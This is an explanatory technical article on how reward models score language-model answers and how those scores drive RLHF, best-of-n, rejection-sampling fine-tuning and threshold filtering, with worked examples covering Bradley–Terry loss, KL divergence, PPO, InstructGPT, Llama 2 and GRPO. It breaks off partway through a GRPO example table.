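# Reward models as scorers in RLHF, rejection sampling and output filtering for language models

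## What is a reward model and what does its score mean?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a request and an answer and returns a number that estimates how good the answer is. Developers of language models mostly train reward models on human judgments, because many qualities people want in an answer are easy to recognise but hard to write down as rules. Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly and became famous with the release of ChatGPT.

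Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from an online course on training language models, compares two answers to the request "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." The first attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The second is a vague remark about light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". Suppose we add a third answer, fluent but wrong, that the sky reflects the colour of the sea, and a reward model gives the three answers scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0.

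Developers can use these scores in three ways. In reinforcement learning, the score serves as the reward, and training adjusts the language model so that answers like the one about scattering become more likely. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers keep only the high-scoring answers and train the model to reproduce them. In output filtering, a deployed system checks the score before showing the user an answer and generates a new one if the score is below a set minimum.

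The same terms apply to all three. The prompt is the request, and the answer is what the model writes back (much of the literature calls it a "completion" or "response"). The policy is the language model that writes the answers, seen as a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt. Writing an answer means drawing one from this distribution. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with a label recording which one was preferred.

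### Building the scorer

Reward models learn from comparisons largely because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The label does not record why, and the reason might have been the correct name, the courteous caveat or the greater length. The reward model has to infer what people tend to like from thousands of such labels.

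Annotators can also rank more than two answers at a time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), which has the same title as the survey, describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model. Annotators ranked four to nine answers per prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 preference pairs. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, and scattering them through the dataset made the reward model overfit, so OpenAI grouped each prompt's pairs into a single update.

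The scorer is a modified language model. A language model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and a final layer converts that list into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). To make a reward model, developers replace the final layer with a much smaller one, called a head, which outputs one number. They run the prompt and the answer through the model together and apply the head to the hidden state at the last token, when the model has processed the whole text. The head computes a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state. In LLaMA 7B, according to Liu and colleagues, the hidden state has 4,096 entries, so the head needs 4,096 weights on top of the roughly seven billion in the body of the model. Training adjusts the body and the head together, usually in a single pass over the preference pairs, because further passes risk overfitting.

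### The Bradley–Terry probability and its loss

Preference pairs contain no scores, only choices, so training needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks one item over another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of an answer is e raised to the power of its score, then for a prompt x and answers a and b

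P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(x, a) is the score of answer a, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss for one preference pair, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the choice the annotator actually made:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ).

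The scattering answer scores 2.0 and the vague one 0.5, so the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the scattering answer is 0.82. If the annotator does prefer it, the loss is 0.20. If the annotator prefers the vague answer, which had a predicted probability of only 0.18, the loss is 1.70. Training raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected one's. The gradient on each score is equal in size to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. Pairs that the model already orders correctly with high confidence therefore change it very little.

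The formula assumes that the odds of people preferring one answer to another depend only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 1.5 means odds of about 4.5 to 1 anywhere on the scale, and a gap of 3.0, as between the scattering answer and the sea answer, means about 20 to 1. If annotators prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Lambert treats the formula as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

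### The missing zero point

Both formulas contain only a difference of scores. Add the same constant to every score for a prompt and it cancels, leaving each probability and each loss exactly where it was. The three answers about the sky show what that does to the numbers:

| | Original scores | Plus 10 | Minus 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering answer | 2.0 | 12.0 | −5.0 |
| Vague answer | 0.5 | 10.5 | −6.5 |
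| Sea answer | −1.0 | 9.0 | −8.0 |
| Chance that scattering beats vague | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Loss if the annotator agrees | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Answers that reach a minimum of 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The three columns fit the preference data equally well, but filtering outputs by a fixed minimum score would give very different results depending on which column was used.

The constant can also differ from one prompt to the next. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. It proves that equivalent functions imply the same preference probabilities and lead to the same best policy under reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The second result explains why RLHF can work despite the ambiguity. The ambiguity still matters when setting a pass mark, because adding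 a constant to a prompt's scores can change which responses pass.

A score ranks answers to the same prompt, and the size of the gap between two scores indicates how lopsided the preference is likely to be. An answer that scores 2.0 may still be bad, since it may only be the least bad of the candidates. A 2.0 on the sky prompt also doesn't indicate a better answer than a 1.2 on a question about drug doses, because the comparisons only link answers to the same prompt.

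A single Bradley–Terry score has no probabilistic meaning of its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes this point and adds that an application such as a safety gate needs an additional calibration step to turn scores into probabilities. Lambert says at one point that reward models output a probability of the input being "of high quality", but the derivation that follows in the same chapter supports only a probability of winning a comparison.

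In a real network, the offsets are not random, because one set of weights produces the scores for all prompts. Similar prompts will tend to get similar offsets, and these may track something useful, but the training objective doesn't ensure this. The head typically includes a bias, a single number added to every score. The preference labels never change it, because the upward push from the preferred answer and the downward push from the rejected one cancel exactly.

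Centering the scores or using graded ratings does not supply the missing zero point. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero over some dataset, but zero then means average for that data, which may be well above or below acceptable. Developers also sometimes use the strength of annotators' preferences. In training Llama 2, Meta required a wider gap between the two scores when the preference was stronger. If annotators rate answers from 1 to 5, a 5 against a 2 could require an extra margin of 3. The loss still depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a 5 against a 2 has the same effect on training as a 4 against a 1.

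*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) observes that the theory also allows comparisons between answers to different prompts. It argues that these comparisons can even improve the labels, since answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality and annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. With enough of them, a single constant for the whole scale would replace the separate constants. But annotators would have to make odd judgments, such as whether an explanation of the sky is better than a piece of tax advice, and even a shared scale would lack a threshold for "good enough". Some reward models do learn such a threshold from additional labels.

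### Other kinds of scorer

The model described so far is a scalar reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Outcome and process reward models also attach a small head to a language model, but they learn from different labels. An outcome reward model learns from single answers marked correct or incorrect and estimates the probability that an answer is correct. A process reward model does something similar for each step of a chain of reasoning. The training labels matter more than the name. Lambert warns that some papers say "outcome reward model" when they mean a Bradley–Terry model trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The scores of such a model still include an arbitrary additive constant, even though every answer in its training data was marked correct or incorrect.

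A generative judge is a language model that writes its assessment as text. Developers give it instructions, the prompt and usually two answers, and ask which is better. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get a score for a single answer from such a judge. A language model first writes a reference answer to the same prompt. The judge then compares the tested answer with the reference twice, once in each order, because judges tend to favour a position. The score is the average probability the judge gives to the tested answer. It measures the chance of beating that particular reference, so a mediocre answer will score well against a weak one. Because the score always lies between 0 and 1, it looks more absolute than it is. Whether judges are more accurate than scalar models is unsettled. In an early comparison by Wang and colleagues, the scalar model did better on data like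 its training data and the judge did better on unfamiliar data, while Lambert finds that judges tend to do worse than scalar models on reward-model benchmarks.

A verifiable reward comes from a program, without a model of human preferences. The program runs unit tests on a piece of code, or compares the final line of a solution with the known answer, and returns pass or fail. On every prompt, a pass means that the check succeeded. The checks can be incomplete, as when a test suite omits a case, and many requests, such as one for a clear explanation of why the sky is blue, have no check to run.

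### What "rejection sampling" refers to

In statistics, rejection sampling is an exact method for sampling from a distribution that is hard to draw from directly. The method draws from an easier distribution and accepts each draw with a probability chosen to correct for the difference between the two. Suppose a sampler produces A and B equally often, but the target distribution is 80% A and 20% B. If every A is accepted and each B is accepted with probability 1/4, the accepted draws will be 80% A and 20% B on average.

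Language-model researchers borrowed the name "rejection sampling" for procedures that generate many answers and keep a few. In Lambert's analogy, the current policy is the distribution that is easy to sample from, high-quality answers are the target, and the reward model is used to accept or reject each answer. The analogy is loose because picking the highest-scoring answer from a batch involves no acceptance probability and no target distribution specified beforehand.

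Two different procedures are called rejection sampling. Best-of-n draws n answers to a prompt when the user asks, returns the one with the highest score, and leaves the policy unchanged. Lambert notes that related techniques are often used in the expensive "Pro" tiers of chat products. The second procedure, called rejection-sampling fine-tuning to avoid confusion, also draws and scores many answers, commonly 10 to 30 or more per prompt, but then runs SFT on the selected ones. This changes the policy, which can then write better answers in a single draw without running a reward model.

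In output filtering, a threshold filter releases an answer only if its score reaches a set minimum. Otherwise, it regenerates the answer or falls back on something else, such as a stock reply. This is closer to statistical rejection sampling than either of the language-model procedures that share the name, because it accepts or rejects draws one at a time, and the accepted answers follow the policy's own distribution restricted to answers that pass. It is also the use most affected by the lack of a fixed zero point in reward scores, because it compares each score with a set minimum rather than with other scores.

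## How can one score serve three purposes?

Reinforcement learning, selecting the best of several answers, and filtering out low-scoring answers all shift probability toward answers that score well. Each starts from a fixed baseline policy, called the reference model, multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that depends on its score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The three uses have different weights.

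Suppose the reference model can give four equally likely answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them 0, 1, 2 and 3. Reinforcement learning with a moderate penalty for drifting from the reference model would ideally give them probabilities in the ratio 1 : 2.7 : 7.4 : 20. Drawing two answers and keeping the better one gives 1 : 3 : 5 : 7. Rejecting every answer that scores below 2 gives 0 : 0 : 1 : 1.

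### Measuring the shift

KL divergence measures how far a policy π has moved from the reference model π_ref on a prompt x:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), summed over all answers y.

The ratio is the factor by which an answer has become more or less likely, and KL is the average logarithm of that factor over the answers the new policy writes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a policy writes two of our four answers with probability 1/2 each, the factor is 2 for both, so KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats. KL is zero only when the two policies match exactly, and it is infinite if the new policy sometimes writes an answer that the reference model never would.

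Developers usually want a high score at a low KL. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that a low KL suggests the policy keeps most of the reference model's abilities. The reward model is also less reliable on text unlike its training data, so true quality can fall as KL grows even while the score rises.

### The optimum of reinforcement learning

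RLHF usually looks for the policy that maximizes

(mean score under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from the reference model. The best possible policy has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, take logarithms and rearrange the formula to express the score as

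r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model's probabilities and leaves

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*.

In the example with β = 1, the weights are e⁰, e¹, e² and e³, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. A very large β would leave the four answers equally likely, and a β close to zero would put almost all the probability on the top one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that concentrating the probability like this is undesirable even if the scores are perfect, because a language model should produce varied text. It treats the reference model as a prior belief about what to write, the scores as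 evidence, and π* as the updated belief.

The formula also shows how the size of a score gap matters. For two answers a and b,

π*(a | x) / π*(b | x) = ( π_ref(a | x) / π_ref(b | x) ) · exp( (r(x, a) − r(x, b)) / β ).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, e raised to the score gap between a and b is the odds that people prefer a to b. With β = 1, the optimum therefore multiplies the reference model's odds by the preference odds. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by the tenth power of the preference odds, so a gap of 1.0 multiplies the reference model's odds by about 22,000 instead of 2.7.

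Nobody can compute π* directly for a real language model, because Z(x) sums over every possible answer. Training algorithms such as PPO and GRPO instead adjust the policy in many small steps, averaging over many prompts, and at best come close to the optimum. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the optimum without training, by drawing 8,192 answers per prompt from the reference model and reweighting them by their exponentiated scores.

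### Best-of-n

Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ. In the example with n = 2, the top answer has probability 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, and the other three have 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning that keeps only the best answer to each prompt trains the policy to imitate this distribution.

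The KL of best-of-n has a simple formula if there are so many possible answers that the same one almost never comes up twice. Let u be an answer's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Draws from the reference model spread evenly over the ranks, while the best of n draws has density n · uⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the factor by which best-of-n changes an answer's probability, so the KL is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the best of n draws is −1/n, which gives

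KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 0.19 nats for n = 2 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) went up to n = 60,000, which still gives only about 10 nats.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The same answer can come up more than once in the n draws, and duplicates add nothing to the choice. If the reference model has two equally likely answers, the KL can never exceed log 2, however many times we draw, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is loose for prompts with few plausible answers, such as a question about the capital of France, even when n is about 20. In the four-answer example, the exact KL of best-of-2 is 0.17, while the formula gives 0.19.

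### The threshold filter

A threshold filter keeps the reference model's own distribution, conditional on passing. If a share p of answers passes (the acceptance rate), each passing answer becomes 1/p times as likely as before. This factor is the same for every passing answer, so the KL is log(1/p). Getting one passing answer takes 1/p draws on average. In the example, a minimum score of 2 lets through half of the draws, so the KL is 0.69 nats and the average is two draws.

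Beirami and colleagues call this procedure "rewind-and-repeat" and show how to estimate its KL without knowing any probabilities. If the filter accepts draw number M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals the KL on average. The sum is 0 for an answer accepted on the first draw and 1.5 for one accepted on the third. An operator could estimate the KL by recording how many draws each query took and averaging the sums.

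Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that, among all policies that always pass a given check, the filtered reference model has the smallest KL divergence from the original. Filtering leaves the relative odds of passing answers unchanged. If the reference model is 100 times more likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America than in Africa, and both sentences pass, the ratio will still be 100 after filtering.

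Fine-tuning alone cannot provide the same guarantee. A language model assigns every token a probability above zero, and standard fine-tuning never reduces one to zero. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned only on texts without the word "bad". It would write the word less often but could still produce it. The same limit applies to reinforcement learning, which can make low-scoring answers very rare but cannot rule them out.

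### Comparing the three

| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Mean score | KL in nats | Draws per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.50 | 0 | 1 |
| RL optimum, β = 1 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 2.49 | 0.44 | 1, after training |
| Best-of-2 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 5/16 | 7/16 | 2.13 | 0.17 | 2 |
| Minimum score of 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.50 | 0.69 | 2 on average |

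The filter and the RL optimum have nearly the same mean score, but the filter moves further from the reference model. It removes the two low-scoring answers completely and does not favour an answer that scores 3 over one that scores 2. Best-of-2 has the lowest mean score and the lowest KL of the three.

For a fairer comparison, we can adjust β until the RL optimum has the same KL as each alternative. At a KL of 0.17 (β of about 1.78), the RL optimum has a mean score of 2.15, barely above best-of-2's 2.13. At a KL of 0.69 (β of about 0.69), its mean score is 2.70, well above the filter's 2.50. No policy can have a higher mean score than the RL optimum at the same KL. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, 2024) shows that any method with a comparable trade-off between score and KL must produce nearly the same distribution as the optimum. Beirami and colleagues find in small worked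 cases that best-of-n comes very close to the best trade-off and that the filter does worse.

The filter does better when draws are limited. If it accepts one answer in n, it needs n draws on average, the same as best-of-n. According to Beirami and colleagues, its output then outscores a fresh draw from the reference model with probability 1 − 1/(2n), counting ties as half, while best-of-n manages at most n/(n + 1). For n = 10, these are 95% and 91%. The filter has the advantage because it can stop as soon as it finds a good answer, whereas best-of-n always draws all ten. But the filter's KL is log n, which is almost one nat higher. The comparison also assumes that the filter accepts exactly one answer in n on every prompt, which a single fixed minimum score won't achieve.

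These results describe an ideal form of reinforcement learning, and real training can differ greatly from it. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement. They suggest that best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the one before, and the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps without a penalty. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a training run whose KL exceeded 25 nats. By the formula above, best-of-n would need about 200 billion draws to move that far. Some of the movement in training may be unrelated to the score, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how strongly different methods optimize.

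### Drawing exactly from the RL optimum

Classical rejection sampling, with the reference model as the easier distribution, can draw from π* without any training. It accepts each answer with probability

exp( (r(x, y) − r_max) / β ),

where r_max is the highest score that any answer to the prompt can get. If it rejects the answer, it draws again. An answer's chance of coming up and being accepted is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ), which is exactly the weighting in π*. In the example with β = 1, it always accepts the answer that scores 3, and accepts the others with probabilities of 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. The average acceptance rate is 0.39, so each accepted answer takes about 2.6 draws. A user would get the same distribution as from a perfectly trained policy, but would have to wait for the extra draws every time.

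The number of draws needed rises quickly when high scores are rare or β is small. If a typical answer scores 1.0 below the best one and β is 0.1, the acceptance rate is about e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000. The method also requires r_max, which nobody knows for a real language model. If the assumed value is too high, the method rejects more answers than necessary. If it is too low, the method always accepts answers that score above it, so the best of them appear less often than they should.

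Liu, Zhao and colleagues therefore used an approximation to produce training data in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2024). They drew 64 answers per prompt, used them to estimate the acceptance probabilities, and kept 8. As β goes to zero, their procedure becomes ordinary selection of the highest-scoring answers. But with a fixed number of draws, the accepted answers may not follow π* closely. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* addresses this by lowering β in stages, so that each stage starts from a distribution close to its target. Going from the reference model to a β of 0.1 in 11 stages would raise the acceptance rate in the case above to about 40% per stage. In an experiment with a three-billion-parameter model, the staged version reached an average score of 2.59, compared with 2.25 for the single-stage version. The scores came from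 a larger reward model that stood in for human judgment.

Another option is to fix the number of draws and choose one with probability proportional to exp( r(x, y) / β ). *Q-Probe* (2024) shows that this also approaches the RL optimum as the number of draws grows. The compute per query is predictable, but with few draws the result only approximates that optimum.

### What each use needs from the score

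Changing the scores of the four answers shows which features of a score matter for each use:

| Change to the scores | RL optimum, β = 1 | Best-of-2 | Minimum score of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 to all four | No change | No change | All four answers pass |
| Double all four | Top answer rises from 0.64 to 0.86 | No change | Three answers pass |
| Swap the top two | Their probabilities swap | Their probabilities swap | No change |

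Reinforcement learning depends on the differences between scores for the same prompt, including their size. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A reward model that ranks all answers correctly but exaggerates some of the differences between their scores will therefore push the policy too hard toward some answers.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, and for large n only the top of that order matters. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that with 64 draws, about half of the selected answers come from the highest-scoring 1% of the reference model's answers. A flaw confined to that 1% would have little effect on a reward model's average accuracy or on best-of-4, but it could determine much of the output at 64 draws. Best-of-n also returns an answer even if every candidate is bad.

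A threshold filter can reject every candidate, but this is useful only if the minimum score means the same thing on every prompt. The reward model must score acceptable answers above the threshold and unacceptable ones below it, and the order of answers within each group doesn't matter. Preference training teaches the model to order answers but leaves the overall level of the scores on each prompt arbitrary.

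All three uses also depend on how often the reference model writes good answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit for any method that works by sampling answers and scoring them. In the worst case, the true quality of the returned answer is at least ¼ · √(C · ε²) below that of the desired answers, where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's answers and C measures how rare the desired answers are. If the goal is one particular answer that the reference model writes 1% of the time, C is 100, and with a typical error (ε) of 0.1 the worst-case shortfall is at least 0.25. Rare answers contribute little to the average error, so a reward model can look accurate overall and still misjudge them.

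### Where the cost falls

Reinforcement learning concentrates computation in training, when the policy writes many answers and the reward model scores them. After training, the policy generates one answer per query, and the reward model doesn't need to run. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning divides the computation in the same way.

Best-of-n and threshold filters need no training beyond that of the reward model, but they add computation to every query. Serving a million queries with best-of-16 means writing and scoring 16 million answers. The draws can run in parallel, so the user may not wait much longer than for a single answer. A filter that draws one answer at a time uses less computation on average if most answers pass, but the wait is unpredictable. With an acceptance rate of one half, one query in eight needs more than three draws. At a rate of 5%, a query needs 20 draws on average, and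 if no answer can reach the minimum score, the filter will run forever unless the number of tries is limited.

Whether a scorer is used in training or at inference also affects how easily developers can correct a bad one. A new reward model changes the output of best-of-n or a filter as soon as it replaces the old one, but a policy trained with the old scores stays the same until someone retrains it.

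## How does the score train a model by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward the KL-penalized optimum through hundreds or thousands of small updates. Each update uses a new batch of answers from the current policy, so the reward model soon has to score answers unlike any that annotators compared.

### One training step

A training step starts with a prompt, which needs no reference answer or label because the reward model scores the policy's response. Suppose the prompt is the question about the sky and the policy writes the scattering answer, which scores 2.0.

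The algorithm then subtracts the KL penalty. The reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before training, reads the same answer and returns the probability that it would have given to each token. The reward for the whole answer is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

If the policy is now 20 times as likely as the reference model to write this answer, and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 · log 20 = 0.30 and the reward is 1.70. Averaged over the policy's answers, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence.

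A reward of 1.70 doesn't yet tell the algorithm what to do. If the policy's answers to this prompt usually earn 1.2, the answer is better than usual and should become more likely. If they usually earn 2.5, it should become less likely. The difference between the reward and the usual reward is the advantage, written Â. The algorithm changes the policy's weights in proportion to

Â · ∇ log π(y | x),

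where ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of change that raises the answer's probability fastest. A negative advantage reverses the direction.

Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the main algorithms differ mostly in how they estimate advantages and how they limit the size of each update.

### PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the standard algorithm of early RLHF. It estimates the usual reward with a value function, a second language model with a head that outputs one number at every token. This number predicts the reward still to come, given the prompt and the answer so far. The value function trains alongside the policy, minimizing the squared difference between its predictions and the actual rewards.

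PPO treats each token as a separate decision. Every token carries its own share of the KL penalty, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. Let r_t be the resulting reward at token t, and V_t the forecast just before that token. The advantage of the token is

Â_t = δ_t + λ · δ_{t+1} + λ² · δ_{t+2} + …, where δ_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t.

Here δ_t measures how much the expected total reward rises when the token is added, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. (The general formula also discounts later rewards, but language-model training usually omits this.) Suppose the forecast is 1.2 after the prompt alone and rises to 1.6 once the answer has mentioned Rayleigh scattering, and the final reward is 1.7, with the whole penalty applied at the end for simplicity. With λ = 0, the words that mention scattering get the credit for the rise of 0.4. With λ = 1, the intermediate forecasts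 cancel, and the first token has an advantage of 1.7 − 1.2 = 0.5. A low λ assigns credit more precisely if the forecasts are good, while a high λ depends less on them.

PPO's other component limits the size of the update. Generating answers is expensive, so developers want to take several gradient steps on each batch, but after the first step the batch comes from a slightly outdated policy. Let ρ be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximizing the average of

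min( ρ · Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â ),

where clip moves ρ to the nearest end of the range if it falls outside, and ε is typically 0.2. Take a token that had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage. The objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and is flat after that, so there is nothing to gain from going further. With a negative advantage, the objective goes flat at 0.08. If an update has moved the token the wrong way, say from 0.10 down to 0.07 despite a positive advantage, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient still pushes the probability back up.

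Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version that used a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74. The version with neither averaged −0.39 because it scored far below the random policy on one task.

RLHF needs both clipping and a KL penalty because they restrain different things. Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch. If each batch allows a 20% rise, a token's probability could go from 0.10 to 0.62 over ten batches without leaving the permitted range. The KL penalty restrains this total movement by comparing the policy with the fixed reference model. This setup takes a lot of memory because PPO keeps four large models running: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and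 the value function.

### From Reddit summaries to InstructGPT

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues showed in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that this procedure could beat imitation of human writing. Their task was to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They started from a GPT-3-style model fine-tuned on the posters' own summaries, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model on them, and ran PPO with a KL penalty. The value function started as a copy of the reward model and shared no weights with the policy, because early errors in a shared network could damage the policy's language skills.

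Human judges then compared each model's summaries with the posters' own. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate. The RLHF models also wrote longer summaries, which judges can prefer because they cover more of the post. Controlling for length lowered the RLHF models' win rate by about 5 percentage points, but judges still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. They gave 45% of that model's summaries the top mark for overall quality, compared with 23% of the posters' own.

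The labels were good but not unanimous. Labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. A reward model trained on such data learns an average of the labelers' preferences, and the experiment showed that this was enough to improve summaries.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from one task to whatever customers asked of OpenAI's models. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers. Supervised fine-tuning used roughly 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, reward model training used roughly 33,000 prompts with rankings, and PPO used roughly 31,000 prompts without human labels. The resulting InstructGPT models came in three sizes, up to 175 billion parameters. All three used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, because training a 175-billion-parameter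 reward model could be unstable and the value function started from the reward model's weights.

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These comparisons measure the combined effect of the demonstrations and the reinforcement learning, but labelers also preferred the models trained with PPO to those trained only on demonstrations. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

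PPO also made the models worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced this decline, without lowering labelers' preference for the models' answers, by mixing in updates that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text. So the KL penalty alone had not preserved all of the starting model's abilities, and the reward model's scores did not reveal the decline because they were trained only to reflect which answers labelers liked.

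They also checked whether the reward model had learned preferences particular to the labelers it was trained on. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained on four, and tested on the fifth. The model's accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out and 72.4% on the groups used in training. The small drop suggests that the model had learned preferences most of these labelers shared, though the company had selected all of them with the same screening test.

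### Merging two scores into one reward

Reinforcement learning maximizes a single number, but developers often want several qualities at once. Meta wanted the chat version of Llama 2 to be both helpful and safe, and these goals conflict when a user makes a dangerous request. Meta expected a single reward model to do poorly at judging both, so it trained one for helpfulness and another for safety. It passed each score through the logistic function to put it between 0 and 1.

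A fixed rule chose which score to use. If Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe answers, or if the safety score was below 0.15, the safety score became the reward. In every other case, the reward was the helpfulness score. The rule works like this on three answers to an untagged prompt:

| Safety score | Helpfulness score | Score used | After undoing the logistic function |
|---|---|---|---|
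| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.14 | −1.82 |

The second and third answers are nearly the same in helpfulness and safety, yet their rewards are 4 units apart. A weighted average would avoid the jump, but it would also let high helpfulness offset poor safety. Meta's rule prevents this below the cutoff, but above it safety has no effect on the reward.

The cutoff therefore matters a lot. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but they included only 55% of all the unsafe answers. At that rate, nearly half of the unsafe answers to untagged prompts would receive their full helpfulness score. The tags on risky prompts partly make up for this.

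Meta then rescaled the chosen scores in two steps. It first undid the logistic function, which squeezes high scores together. Scores of 0.90 and 0.99, for example, are 2.2 and 4.6 on the original scale. Meta then whitened the results, shifting and scaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without whitening, the strength of the KL penalty would depend on the scales of the two reward models. Meta set β to 0.01 for its smaller models and 0.005 for its larger ones. PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations, each taking about five and a half minutes for the 70-billion-parameter model.

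### GRPO

A value function is hard to train for language models. It has to forecast the outcome at every token, but the reward model usually gives a score only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, removes the value function and estimates the usual reward by sampling. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the policy write a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each with the rest. The advantage of answer i is

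Â_i = ( r_i − mean of the group's scores ) / ( standard deviation of the group's scores ),

and every token in the answer gets this same advantage. Suppose the policy writes four answers that score 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3, so the deviations are −2, −1, 0 and 3. Their squares average 3.5, which makes the standard deviation 1.87. Dividing by it gives the advantages in the first row below.

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
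|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | 3 | 1.87 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
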